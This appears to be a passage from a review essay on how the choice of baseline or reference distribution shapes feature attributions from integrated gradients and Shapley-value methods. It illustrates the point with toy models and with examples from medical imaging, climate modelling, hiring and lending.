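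A baseline needs more than an output near zero. Altering a picture of a microscope very slightly can produce an image that still looks like a microscope but has an "elephant" score of exactly zero. If we used that image as the baseline for a picture of an elephant, the heatmap would partly reflect the microscope. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore also want the baseline to contain no signal. They acknowledge that random noise would qualify too, but they prefer black partly because it may show edges more cleanly.

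For text, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" uses an embedding of zeros as the baseline, which doesn't correspond to any word. The paper's reasoning is that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so a word with no importance at all would have an embedding of zero. This represents absence differently from the black image, which is a valid picture with nothing in it.

### Axioms that take the baseline as given

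Sundararajan and colleagues also defend their method with axioms, properties that any good attribution method should have. They turned to axioms because they could not think of an experimental test that would distinguish faults in the attribution method from faults in the model or side effects of altering the data.

The sensitivity axiom requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score. Plain gradients break it when the output has flattened out, as in the example of the lender that awards a point for time in the job. The implementation invariance axiom requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation break it because they replace gradients with ratios of larger changes, for which the chain rule does not hold in general.

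Three further axioms require completeness, linearity, and a score of zero for any feature that the model ignores. Linearity means that the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a cost-sharing theorem to argue that only path methods, which add up gradients along a route from the baseline to the input, always satisfy these three axioms and implementation invariance. To choose a route, they add a symmetry axiom. If swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they must get equal scores. Among methods that use a single path, only the straight line guarantees this.

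Later work has extended the list of axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives several sets of axioms that uniquely characterize integrated gradients. Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026), in *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)*, list eight axioms that integrated gradients satisfies. They prove that a single-baseline version of the Shapley value also satisfies all eight, as does a family of methods between the two.

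Integrated gradients satisfies all these axioms for any given baseline, whether it is a black image, a white image or a picture of a microscope. The axioms may therefore be a good reason to use the method once we have a baseline, but they don't give us a reason to prefer one baseline to another.

One of the eight axioms, affine scale invariance, does clarify the experiment in which Kindermans and colleagues shifted every pixel. It requires attributions to stay the same when the units or zero point change, as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, provided the baseline is converted along with the input. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, repeated the experiment but shifted the baseline too, and the heatmap stayed the same when every pixel shifted by an equal amount. Tan reports that the heatmap did change with a cross-shaped shift. The axiom rules out such a change if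 the two networks have identical outputs, so the second network probably did not fully compensate for the cross.

### Three baselines with the same output

The product f = x₁·x₂ at the input (1, 1) shows how much the axioms leave undetermined. The gradient for x₁ is x₂, and the gradient for x₂ is x₁.

From the baseline (0, 0), both features rise together from 0 to 1. Each feature's gradient averages 1/2 along the path, and each feature changes by 1, so each scores 1/2. From (1, 0) or (0, 1), only one feature changes, and it gets all the credit.

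| Baseline | Output there | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The output is 0 at all three baselines, so every row explains why the output is 1 rather than 0. The output contrast therefore does not determine the attribution. For any b between 0 and 1, the baseline (0, b) also has an output of 0, and it gives x₁ a score of (1 + b)/2 and x₂ a score of (1 − b)/2. With b = 0.5, the scores are 0.75 and 0.25. Together with the baselines (a, 0), this lets us split the credit however we like without changing the gap in output. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend choosing a baseline with an output of zero, but that does not narrow the choice, because all of these baselines qualify.

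Swapping x₁ and x₂ never changes the product, but the symmetry axiom requires equal scores only when the baseline gives both features the same value. It therefore applies to the baseline (0, 0) but not to (1, 0). Requiring equal baseline values would still leave more than one possible baseline. From (0.5, 0.5), for example, where the output is 0.25, each feature scores 0.375.

### Black pixels and black backgrounds

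The factor (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) gives a score of zero to any feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) illustrate this in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* with an image classifier, Inception V4, that correctly recognises a killer whale. With a black baseline, the heatmap does not highlight the black parts of the whale. If the baseline is another colour, pixels of that colour score zero instead.

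A crude whale detector might multiply the darkness of an animal's back by the brightness of the white patch behind its eye. For a killer whale, both values are 1. With a black picture as the baseline, (1, 0), the back is as dark as the whale's but the patch is missing, so the patch gets all the credit. With a white picture as the baseline, (0, 1), the back gets all the credit. The detector needs both features, and it outputs 0 for both blank pictures.

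Whether the score of zero for the whale's back is a mistake depends on the comparison we had in mind. If we want to know why the output for this photograph differs from the output for a black picture, the score is correct. Lipton's difference condition also requires it, since the black back has an exact counterpart in the black picture. The network may well need the black back to recognise a whale, just as Smith needed syphilis to develop paresis, but something present in both cases cannot explain the difference between them.

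If we chose black to represent absence, the score is misleading, because painting a whale's back black does not remove it. To find out what the back contributed, we would have to compare the photograph with one in which the back is missing. Sturmfels and colleagues point out that the purpose of a baseline is to give missing features a score of zero. But most networks need a number for every pixel, and no number means "missing".

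Most people who use a black baseline probably intend the second comparison, because Sundararajan and colleagues presented that baseline as representing the absence of objects. The formula still computes the first comparison.

Sturmfels and colleagues give a similar example with medical records. Suppose a model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient has a recorded level of 0, which would be fatal. With a baseline of zeros, blood sugar gets a score of 0, although it is the reason the model predicts that the patient is at risk.

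### Other ways to remove information

Researchers have proposed many alternatives to a single colour. Sturmfels and colleagues examine one that moves each pixel as far as possible from its actual value, so that black becomes white and white becomes black. No pixel then gets a zero just because it matches the baseline. In the whale detector, this baseline is (0, 0), which splits the credit equally. But they object that this baseline contains a lot of information about the original image, so it doesn't represent an absence of information. It resembles a photographic negative, in which the whale's outline is still visible.

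Blurring the photograph removes detail in a way that looks natural to people, but it barely changes a pixel whose neighbours are similar. The middle of the whale's back stays black after blurring, so it again gets almost no credit, and the heatmap favours edges and fine texture. Random noise avoids this bias, but some of its pixels will match the photograph by chance. The usual remedy is to average over many noisy baselines.

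To compare these options, Sturmfels and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring pixels from 1,000 correctly classified images and measured how quickly the correct class's logit fell. Uniform noise and baselines drawn from the training images did well. The blurred baseline did equally well when they deleted pixels by blurring them. This kind of test must replace the deleted pixels with something, so it assumes what a missing pixel looks like and may favour baselines that make the same assumption. Sturmfels and colleagues do not name a best baseline.

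Tan argues that "uninformative" can mean three different things. A black image is uninformative to people, and the average training image is uninformative about the data, but either may still tell the model something. For a classifier that distinguishes black images from white ones, a black image is as informative as any input can be. Tan therefore looks for an input that is uninformative to the model, meaning one for which its class probabilities pₖ are as even as possible. This is the input with the highest entropy,

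H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

which gradient ascent can search for directly. The same baseline then serves for every prediction the model makes.

Tan tested the idea on small artificial datasets in which only certain features determined the label, so the right attribution was known. The baselines that produced the closest attributions also had nearly the highest entropy. On handwritten digits, the best baselines for two networks again lay near the point of highest entropy, which was close to zero. In two other networks that point was far from zero, and the best baselines shifted in the same direction. This suggests that zero works well for some networks only because their predictions there happen to be undecided. The evidence from digits is weaker because nobody knows the right attribution for a digit. Tan instead used a vote among existing attribution methods, which have baselines of their own.

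Maximum entropy also does not generally determine a single input. With ten classes, equal probabilities impose nine conditions, while a standard image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so a huge number of inputs will usually satisfy them. The product example shows that baselines with the same output can give very different scores. Tan considered only images of one uniform shade in most of these experiments, which narrows the choice but reintroduces the problem of matching colours.

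### When the missing signal is the disease

In medical data, a value of zero can be a sign of disease. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, describe manometry, in which a catheter measures pressure along the oesophagus during a swallow. Some swallowing disorders show up as weak or absent pressure. With a baseline of zeros, the area that reveals the disease most resembles the baseline. A collapsed lung poses a similar problem because it can appear as a dark region on a chest X-ray.

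Geiger and colleagues propose a healthy version of the same patient's scan as the baseline. They first train a network to compress scans into short codes and reconstruct them. They then adjust the code for the patient's scan until the classifier is confident that the reconstructed scan is normal. The result is a counterfactual, an artificial scan showing how the patient might look without the disease.

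They tested several baselines on 80 manometry recordings, 263 chest X-rays and 277 brain scans with tumours, all of which the classifiers had diagnosed correctly. Each had a mask marking the diseased area. The table gives the chance that a pixel inside the mask scores higher than one outside it (the area under the ROC curve), so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
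|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| All ones | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Blurred scan | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Uniform noise | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Healthy counterfactual | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

The counterfactual helped most in manometry, where missing pressure matters most. It also reduced the share of attribution outside the mask from 0.85 with zeros to 0.73. In the brain scans, where most tumours appear bright, a baseline of zeros did just as well. On the X-rays, the all-ones baseline was best, and Geiger and colleagues say their method sometimes failed to produce realistic healthy X-rays. Averaging over 50 counterfactuals raised the score to 0.82 for the X-rays and 0.94 for the brain scans.

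Matching values do not entirely explain the manometry results. The all-zeros baseline did better than the all-ones baseline, even though ones differ most from areas of low pressure. It may also matter that the healthy recording is realistic, whereas the other baselines are unlike anything a classifier is trained on.

These scores measure whether a heatmap highlights what doctors consider diseased, which may differ from what the classifier used. If the counterfactual changes only the diseased area, every pixel elsewhere must score zero, which Geiger and colleagues count as an advantage. But if a classifier relied on a label in the corner of the X-ray and the counterfactual left that label unchanged, the heatmap would give the label a score of zero and the classifier would look more trustworthy than it was.

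Even a single kind of recording may have several possible baselines that represent absence. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) explains models that detect depression from electrical activity in the brain. It compares a baseline of zeros, which represents no signal, with random noise that has the same mean and variance as the training data. The noise keeps the signal's usual strength but removes its pattern over time, so someone who wants to know which rhythms the model relies on has reason to prefer it.

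### Baselines from the opposite class

A doctor who asks why a model called a sample cancerous usually wants to know why the model didn't call it healthy. This suggests using a healthy baseline, even when the disease does not involve a missing signal. *Identifying common transcriptome signatures of cancer by interpreting deep learning models* does this for gene activity. Its baseline is the median of normal tissue samples, calculated in a compressed representation of the data. The study uses a variant of integrated gradients that Jha, Aicher and colleagues (2020) developed for problems in genetics in *Enhanced Integrated Gradients*.

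The choice of baseline can change which genes score highly. With a baseline of zeros, a gene that is equally active in tumours and normal tissue could get a high score, because its activity is far from zero in both. With normal tissue as the baseline, it scores about zero, which is more useful to someone looking for what distinguishes a tumour.

In *IG²*, Zhuo and Ge (2024) interpret integrated gradients as explaining why the model predicts A for the input rather than B for the baseline. A baseline from the opposite class fits this description well because it supplies both the foil and the comparison input. But the explanation also depends on which baseline is chosen from that class. If a tumour sample is compared with the median of normal tissue from many people, rather than with normal tissue from the same patient, some of the differences would reflect age or sex.

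Zhuo and Ge construct a baseline for each picture by changing it in small steps until the network's internal representation of it is close to that of a reference picture from another class. In a photograph of a Doberman, a black baseline assigns credit to the white background and none to the dog's black coat, while their baseline assigns credit to the dog's body. However, the method is designed to make the changes that move the network's representation most, and a person might not notice them. As the microscope example shows, a very small change can alter a network's answer. The baseline may therefore reflect what the network is sensitive to more than how Dobermans differ from another breed.

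### One forecast, four questions

Climate research has no healthy or empty state to serve as an obvious baseline. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, trained a network on 70 simulations of the climate from 1850 to 2100 and tested it on another 10. The network receives a map of one year's temperatures in one simulation and predicts the global average temperature for that year across all 80 simulations. To do this well, it has to ignore natural fluctuations such as El Niño, which differ between simulations.

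For one simulated map of 2022, the network predicted 15.4°C. Mamalakis and colleagues explained this number with four baselines.

| Baseline | Output there | Sum of scores | Where the largest scores were |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | about 0°C | about 15.4°C | Between 55°S and 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
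| 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

With zeros as the baseline, the scores explain why the planet is not at freezing point, and much of the attribution goes to the warm tropics. With the 1850–1880 average as the baseline, the scores explain why 2022 was warmer than the nineteenth century. The Himalayas are then among the most important regions, though they hardly matter with a baseline of zeros. Mamalakis and colleagues consider these different explanations useful because scientists can choose the baseline that fits their question.

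The baseline of zeros is the hardest to defend here. It represents 0°C everywhere, which never occurs in the data, and its meaning depends on the temperature scale. If the temperatures had been in kelvins, a baseline of zeros would have meant absolute zero.

The other baselines show that a low score does not always mean the input matches the baseline. One baseline, the simulated year 2025, had a strong El Niño pattern in the eastern Pacific that 2022 lacked, yet that region scored low. Mamalakis and colleagues infer that the network had learned to ignore El Niño. The high latitudes warmed a lot between the 1850–1880 baseline and 2022 but also scored low, perhaps because their temperatures vary so much from year to year. Mamalakis and colleagues publish maps of how 2022 differs from each baseline alongside the heatmaps, so readers can see whether a region scored low because it had barely changed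 or because the network ignored the change.

They think classification is different because its classes already supply the alternatives, so they argue that a single baseline with no information should suffice. The product example counts against this, because its alternative output is fixed at 0 and the scores still range from all the credit for x₁ to all the credit for x₂. Doctors comparing a tumour with healthy tissue and engineers checking whether a classifier uses the background of a photograph also ask different questions, even if the classes are the same.

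*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* agrees that a system that is always changing has no clear "null" state. For weather forecasts, it suggests baselines such as the average for the time of year, a reference forecast or another forecast from the same ensemble (a set of forecasts with slightly different starting points). It recommends basing the choice on the scientific question and reporting the baseline with every attribution.

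Its analysis of the Lorenz-63 system shows why the report matters. The system's state moves around two lobes, and near the centre between them a tiny change can decide which lobe it circles next. Plain gradients are largest there, but integrated gradients with the average state as the baseline gives every variable a low score. A forecaster who took those low scores to mean that errors in the starting conditions were harmless would be wrong where such errors matter most.

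### The path from baseline to input

Even with a fixed baseline, we have to choose a path from it to the input. For f = x₁·x₂ and the baseline (0, 0), suppose we raise x₁ to 1 first and then x₂. The output stays at 0 during the first move and rises to 1 during the second, so x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores 1. The opposite order reverses the scores. The straight-line path gives each feature 1/2, and so does the Shapley value, which averages the two orders.

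Integrated gradients, which follows a straight line from the baseline to the input, can give different scores from the Shapley value. Sundararajan and colleagues consider f = min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers, with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3). Along the line, x₁ is the smaller number, so integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. The Shapley value gives each 1/2, because neither feature raises the output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

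The path also determines which inputs the method tests. A straight line from a black picture passes through darkened versions of the photograph, and Sarpong and Commey note that the early part of such a line may lie outside the range of the training data. The network's gradients there may not reflect anything it learned. A realistic baseline doesn't fully solve this, since a point halfway between two real weather maps may be physically impossible.

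*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) gives some parts of the path more weight than others by placing baselines at many points along the line. If these points are evenly spread, gradients count for more the closer they are to the input. In the product example, each feature's score falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The total, 2/3, equals the output at the input minus the average output along the line (1/3), and no longer the difference between the outputs at the input and the original baseline.

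Some paths make the results less sensitive to the baseline, at least on benchmarks. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses a path that adds an image's broad structure before its fine detail. It evaluates heatmaps for 500 images with DiffID, a score for which higher is better. With black, average-colour and blurred baselines, the straight line scored 0.156, 0.272 and 0.304, and the new path scored 0.345, 0.325 and 0.314. The improvement with a black baseline is large, but the new path's three heatmaps could still disagree despite their similar scores, with one giving the whale's back no credit and another giving it half.

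## Averaging over many baselines and the search for a default question

In the whale detector, a black baseline gives all the credit to the white patch, and a white baseline gives it all to the black back. Averaging the scores from the two baselines gives each feature half. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) applies this idea to a whole dataset. Its method, expected gradients, draws many baselines from the training data, calculates integrated gradients from each one and averages the results. The training data then serve as a reference distribution, a weighted collection of baselines. Because of completeness, the averaged scores add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output over the data.

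For a weighted sum, averaging scores over many baselines gives the same scores as a single comparison with the average input. In the loan example, income scores −2 whether we compare the applicant with the average applicant or with every applicant in turn and average the scores. If the model has curves or interactions, the two procedures usually give different scores.

### The Shapley value

SHAP and related methods also average over baselines, but they use the Shapley value instead of gradients. Suppose a model has two features, and let v(S) be its output when only the features in the set S are present. The Shapley value of feature 1 is

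φ₁ = ½·[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½·[v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

The first bracket is what feature 1 adds if it arrives first, and the second is what it adds if it arrives after feature 2. With more features, we average over every possible order.

The Shapley value is the only method that satisfies four axioms much like those for integrated gradients: completeness, symmetry, linearity, and a score of zero for any feature that never adds anything. Researchers often cite this uniqueness as a reason to use the Shapley value.

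The formula requires an output for every set of features, including sets with some features missing. In the economic problems for which game theorists developed the Shapley value, a missing player doesn't take part, for example by not using a service whose cost the others share. But a model needs a value for every feature, so someone has to choose replacements for the missing ones. Anh (2025) remarks that AI lacks the truly neutral baseline available in economics.

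*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) shows how much this decision matters with a toy model for a moving company. The model has two features, whether an applicant is male and whether they lift well, and it outputs 1 ("hire") only for men who lift well. Of the applicants, 50% are men who lift well, 40% are men who do not, and 10% are women, none of whom lift well.

Consider a man who lifts well. If the baseline is a woman who does not, neither feature raises the output without the other, so each scores ½. If the baseline is a man who does not lift well, sex scores 0 and lifting scores 1. If the baseline is another man who lifts well, both score 0. Weighting these comparisons by how common each type of applicant is gives

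sex: 0.1·½ + 0.4·0 + 0.5·0 = 0.05

lifting: 0.1·½ + 0.4·1 + 0.5·0 = 0.45

The scores add up to 0.5, the difference between this applicant's output of 1 and the average output of 0.5.

We could also have filled in the missing features from the whole applicant pool, averaged the outputs, and applied the Shapley formula once. The answer would have been the same, because Merrick and Taly prove that when a method draws missing features from a fixed reference distribution, its attribution equals the average of the attributions for the individual baselines. Such an attribution therefore summarizes many comparisons, each between the input and one other input.

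Merrick and Taly compare four Shapley-based methods on this model and on a simpler one that hires every man and no women. The table gives the scores for the same applicant.

| Method | Where the missing features come from | Hires all men: sex, lifting | Hires men who lift well: sex, lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, as first defined | Applicants who match on the features present | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.028, 0.472 |
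| KernelSHAP | All applicants | 0.10, 0 | 0.05, 0.45 |
| QII | All applicants, drawing each feature separately | 0.10, 0 | 0.075, 0.475 |
| IME | All possible values, equally weighted | 0.50, 0 | 0.375, 0.375 |

All four methods use the Shapley value, and these results are exact. Most of the methods give sex and lifting unequal scores in the model that requires both. Merrick and Taly find this surprising, but 90% of applicants are men, so being male does little to explain why this applicant did better than the pool. IME gives the two features equal scores because half of its imaginary applicants are men and half are good lifters.

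### Marginal and conditional references

SHAP's original definition gives lifting a score of 0.05 in the model that hires all men, although that model ignores lifting. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes a procedure that shows why. We start with all the applicants and reveal the features of the applicant we are explaining one at a time. After each step, we remove everyone who does not match and average the model's output over those who remain. At the start the average is 0.9. If we first reveal that the applicant lifts well, only men remain and the average rises to 1, so lifting gets 0.1 for that order. If we reveal his sex first, lifting adds nothing. Lifting's score is the average over the two orders, which is 0.05.

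Researchers call this kind of reference conditional, because the values that fill in for missing features depend on the features present. The other three methods in the table use marginal references, which ignore that dependence. Merrick and Taly's averaging result does not cover conditional references, because the comparison group shrinks as we reveal more features. We therefore can't describe the scores as a comparison with one fixed group of applicants.

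Conditional scores can mislead someone who is checking a model for bias. A reader who saw equal scores of 0.05 would think the model relied equally on sex and lifting, when it relies only on sex. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a model that predicts how diabetes will progress. The model ignored seven of its ten features, yet all seven got nonzero conditional scores. Conditional scores also fail to distinguish between features when no other patient shares any of a patient's exact values. Revealing any one feature then rules out everyone else, so every feature gets the same score. Sundararajan and Najmi say that adding a tiny amount of noise to the data is enough to cause this. They conclude that the uniqueness result is meaningless as a defence of Shapley attributions, because researchers can apply the Shapley value in so many ways.

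In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) describe an argument for conditional references. A model that never receives an applicant's race may still use a close proxy for it, such as neighbourhood. A marginal method would give race a score of zero, while a conditional method could reveal the connection. Marginal methods also create combinations of features that never occur. If one feature is the product of two others, replacing only one of the three usually produces an impossible input, which the model was never trained on. Kumar and colleagues cite work showing that someone can exploit this by building a model that discriminates against real people but behaves fairly on the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP tests.

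Kumar and colleagues call the choice between marginal and conditional scores a catch-22. It seems less troubling if we treat the scores as answers to different questions. Marginal scores describe how the model uses a feature, while conditional scores describe what learning the feature's value would tell us about the model's output, and someone investigating bias may need to know both.

### What an average can hide

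An average score can be correct and still give the wrong impression of a feature's importance. Merrick and Taly trained a model to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the hour, temperature, humidity, season and whether it was a working day. For 9 p.m. on a day in May, it predicted 210 rentals, compared with an average prediction of 151. Averaged over the data, temperature scored 47, humidity 7, hour 3, season 2 and working day 1. The hour had the largest score in absolute value in over 60% of the individual comparisons, although its low average makes it seem almost irrelevant.

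Large positive and negative scores had cancelled out. When Merrick and Taly sorted the comparisons into five groups with similar scores, the hour's average score was +140 in one group, where the average prediction for the baselines was 28 rentals, and −247 in another, where it was 375. Presumably, 9 p.m. is much busier than the middle of the night and much quieter than rush hour. Merrick and Taly recommend checking how widely the scores vary before relying on their average.

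The cancellation also makes the average hard to estimate from a small sample. With 100 randomly chosen baselines, the hour's score was −10, with a 95% confidence interval of −36 to 15. With the full test set, the interval narrowed to 0 to 5.1.

A poor reference distribution can also produce a misleading average without any cancellation. Merrick and Taly explained why an income model gave a low score to a highly educated person. With IME's reference, which weights all possible values equally, capital gains received an attribution of −0.79, almost the entire result. The person had no capital gains, but neither did over 90% of the people in the data. Almost every imaginary person in the reference had some, because a random draw is unlikely to be exactly zero.

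### Choosing the question first

Merrick and Taly conclude that users should decide on a contrastive question before calculating anything, and use it to choose the reference distribution. To explain to a student why grading software gave an essay a B+, for example, they suggest comparing the essay with those that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with all essays.

Merrick and Taly applied this rule to a model that predicts whether borrowers will default, trained on data from the company Lending Club. A high-income applicant had a score of 0.28, which was too high for acceptance. They explained the score first against all applicants and then against only those the model would accept.

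| Compared with | Average score | Recently opened accounts | Address | Debt-to-income ratio | Credit score | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applicants | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Recently opened accounts are the main reason in both rows. But the debt-to-income ratio, credit score and income seem irrelevant in the first row and together make up 0.07 of the 0.23 gap in the second. Most applicants in this example are rejected, so the first row mostly compares one rejected applicant with other rejected applicants. An applicant who asked why the lender had refused them would want the second row.

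The rule draws on *Norm Theory* (Kahneman and Miller, 1986), an influential psychological account of how people judge whether something is normal. On this account, an event brings to mind similar experiences or imagined alternatives, and people construct a norm from these on the spot instead of comparing the event with expectations they formed in advance. A B+ might remind one student of last term's A− and another of a friend's C. Merrick and Taly infer that the right references may depend on the context and on who is asking.

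Norm theory gives good reason to expect intended contrasts to vary, but it also suggests a difficulty for the rule. Merrick and Taly want users to choose references deliberately, whereas in norm theory the alternatives come to mind spontaneously. People may therefore find it hard to say what they are comparing an outcome with, even when it surprises them.

### A proposal for one default question

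In *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, Hentschel (2026) proposes a single default question: why does the model predict f(x) rather than what it would predict with no information about the case? He calls the uninformed prediction neutral and writes it as f₀. This is the mean outcome for a model that predicts a number, and the overall frequency of each class for a classifier. For example, if a tenth of all images show a seven, the neutral probability of "seven" is 10%.

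Many different inputs can receive the neutral prediction, f₀. Hentschel's method averages integrated gradients over real inputs that receive it, giving more weight to the more common kinds. Few real inputs receive exactly f₀, so the software weights each training input by how close its prediction is to f₀. It then adjusts the weights slightly to make the average prediction exactly f₀.

Hentschel illustrates the method with

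f = (x₁ − 1)² + x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The average of (x₁ − 1)² is 2, and the average of x₂ is 0, so f₀ is 2. But the average input, (0, 0), has an output of only 1. This is because of the squared term. For example, the outputs at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) are 4 and 0, which average 2, although the point halfway between them has an output of 1.

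The model is a sum of two separate terms, so each feature's score is just the change in its own term. For a baseline b, the scores are

IG₁ = (x₁ − 1)² − (b₁ − 1)²

IG₂ = x₂ − b₂

The table shows how these formulas explain the output of 4 at the input (−1, 0). It includes two single baselines that also receive the neutral prediction.

| Compared with | Average output there | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ | Sum |
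|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average input, (0, 0) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| All inputs (expected gradients) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Real inputs with a prediction near 2 (Hentschel) | 2 | 2.44 | −0.44 | 2 |
| The input (0, 1) | 2 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| The input (1, 2) | 2 | 4 | −2 | 2 |

In Hentschel's simulation, x₂ averages 0.44 among inputs with predictions near 2, because an input with x₁ near 0 needs x₂ near 1 to reach that prediction. The input we are explaining has x₂ = 0, which is average for the population but low for this group, so x₂ gets a negative score.

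Hentschel distinguishes two kinds of error. With the average input as the baseline, the scores add up to 3 instead of 2, so they explain the wrong gap. Expected gradients explains the right gap but, in his view, divides it wrongly between the features. More data would not fix either error.

The first is clearly an error for anyone who meant to compare the output with f₀, and we can detect it by adding up the scores. The second is an error only if we should compare the input with real inputs that each receive the neutral prediction. Someone who wants to know how this input differs from the population as a whole should prefer the scores from expected gradients.

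In Hentschel's tests on real data, his method and expected gradients ranked features similarly overall but differed more on individual explanations. For a classifier trained on small images of handwritten digits, the two methods' average importance scores for each pixel had a correlation of 0.989, compared with about 0.75 between his method and a black baseline. But the two methods agreed on the most important pixel in only about 55% of individual images. In a model of house prices, their overall rankings were almost identical, but the most important feature differed for roughly a fifth of the houses.

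### The argument for a default

Hentschel's case for the default question rests on four premises:

1. To explain a prediction is to explain why the model made it rather than some other prediction.
2. If nobody has specified the other prediction, we should use the one that contains no information about the case.
3. That prediction is the mean outcome or, for a classifier, the frequency of each class.
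4. We should compare the input with real inputs that each receive that prediction.

The least controversial premise is the one about alternative predictions, at least for scores that satisfy completeness, because they already divide the difference between two outputs. It also improves on the usual practice of choosing a convenient baseline, such as a black image, and accepting whatever output the model produces for it.

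Making the uninformed prediction the default is harder to justify. Hentschel argues that every other benchmark brings in additional information, but people who ask for explanations usually have some already. A doctor who knows that a patient is 80 years old may want to know why the predicted risk is high for an 80-year-old, and a comparison with patients of all ages would mostly tell her that the patient is old. The uninformed prediction is one of several possible points of comparison, and it may not be the one she has in mind.

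Kumar and colleagues make a related objection to treating the average output as a foil. People tend to ask for explanations when something is unexpected, but the average may not be a result that anyone expected, or even one that can occur. The model that hires all men and no women outputs only 0 or 1, so no applicant receives the average prediction of 0.9. Only a group with nine men for every woman averages 0.9, which is the same mix as the whole applicant pool.

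People who agree that the baseline should be an uninformed prediction may still disagree about what that prediction is. Tan's maximum-entropy baseline gives every class the same probability, whereas Hentschel uses the classes' actual frequencies. Suppose 1% of people in the training data have a disease, and a model gives a patient a 30% chance of having it. In log odds, the patient's scores must add up to about +3.75 if the baseline is Hentschel's 1%, but about −0.85 if it is Tan's 50%, so the same risk counts as high under one and low under the other. Hentschel's choice seems better here because most people would consider a 30% risk of a rare disease alarming. But Hentschel's baseline depends on who is in the training data. If the model had been trained only on people with symptoms, the disease might have been common among them, and the same 30% could have been below average.

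The last premise is meant to settle how to divide the gap, since many reference distributions have the same average output. Hentschel acknowledges this in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (2026), which applies his proposal to Shapley values. He argues that averaging over all the data mixes inputs with predictions far above and far below f₀, and that we should instead use inputs for which the model's output is neutral. The bicycle example supports him up to a point, because very quiet and very busy times partly cancelled each other out in the hour's score.

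Inputs with similar predictions can still give conflicting explanations. In two of Merrick and Taly's five groups of comparisons, the average predictions were 131 and 128 rentals, fairly close to the overall average of 151, but the hour scored +31 in one group and −57 in the other. These are group averages, so the individual predictions may have varied widely, but they suggest that comparing only against inputs with neutral predictions would not prevent all cancellation. In Hentschel's example, the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 2) both have an output of exactly 2 but give x₁ scores of 3 and 4.

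Hentschel accepts that questions other than his own are legitimate. If an applicant asks why a lender rejected rather than accepted them, Hentschel says accepted applicants are a natural reference. If parents ask why their newborn daughter's predicted adult height differs from the benchmark for girls, the reference should include only girls. He also allows questions about decision thresholds and comparisons between two classes. He calls these questions contextual and reserves "canonical" for the neutral one.

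This brings him close to Merrick and Taly, who also think the question should determine the reference, but they differ on what to do when nobody has asked a specific question. A default makes results comparable and reproducible in that case. When Hentschel repeatedly drew 100 digit images at random as the reference for SHAP, the results from two draws shared on average only about 92% of their ten most important pixels, whereas his procedure always selects the same images from the same data and model. But other fixed conventions, such as always using the full training set, would have the same advantages. Comparability and reproducibility also do not make the neutral question more likely to be the one a particular person had in mind.

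### References defined by outputs or distributions

Other methods from 2026 also avoid asking the user for a baseline input. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) follows Tan in using equal class probabilities as the reference. It starts from the image being explained and changes the pixels in small steps so that the model's probabilities approach equality. It tries to follow the shortest path from the original probabilities to equal ones, using a standard statistical measure of distance, and adds up gradients along the way.

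The process still ends at one picture, which serves as the baseline. The scores add up to the difference between the logit for the original picture and the logit for the final one, whether or not the probabilities have become equal by then. The user no longer has to choose a baseline, but the one the software reaches depends on settings such as the maximum step size and how strongly it smooths the image.

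Geiger and colleagues define an ideal baseline for medical scans that also has a neutral prediction. It would differ from the patient's scan only in the features responsible for the prediction. This baseline, like Martino and Tschiatschek's, is specific to each case, whereas Hentschel uses the same group of real inputs for every case. His method is less likely to hide a classifier's reliance on a label in the corner of an X-ray, because many of the other patients' X-rays in the group would have a different label or none.

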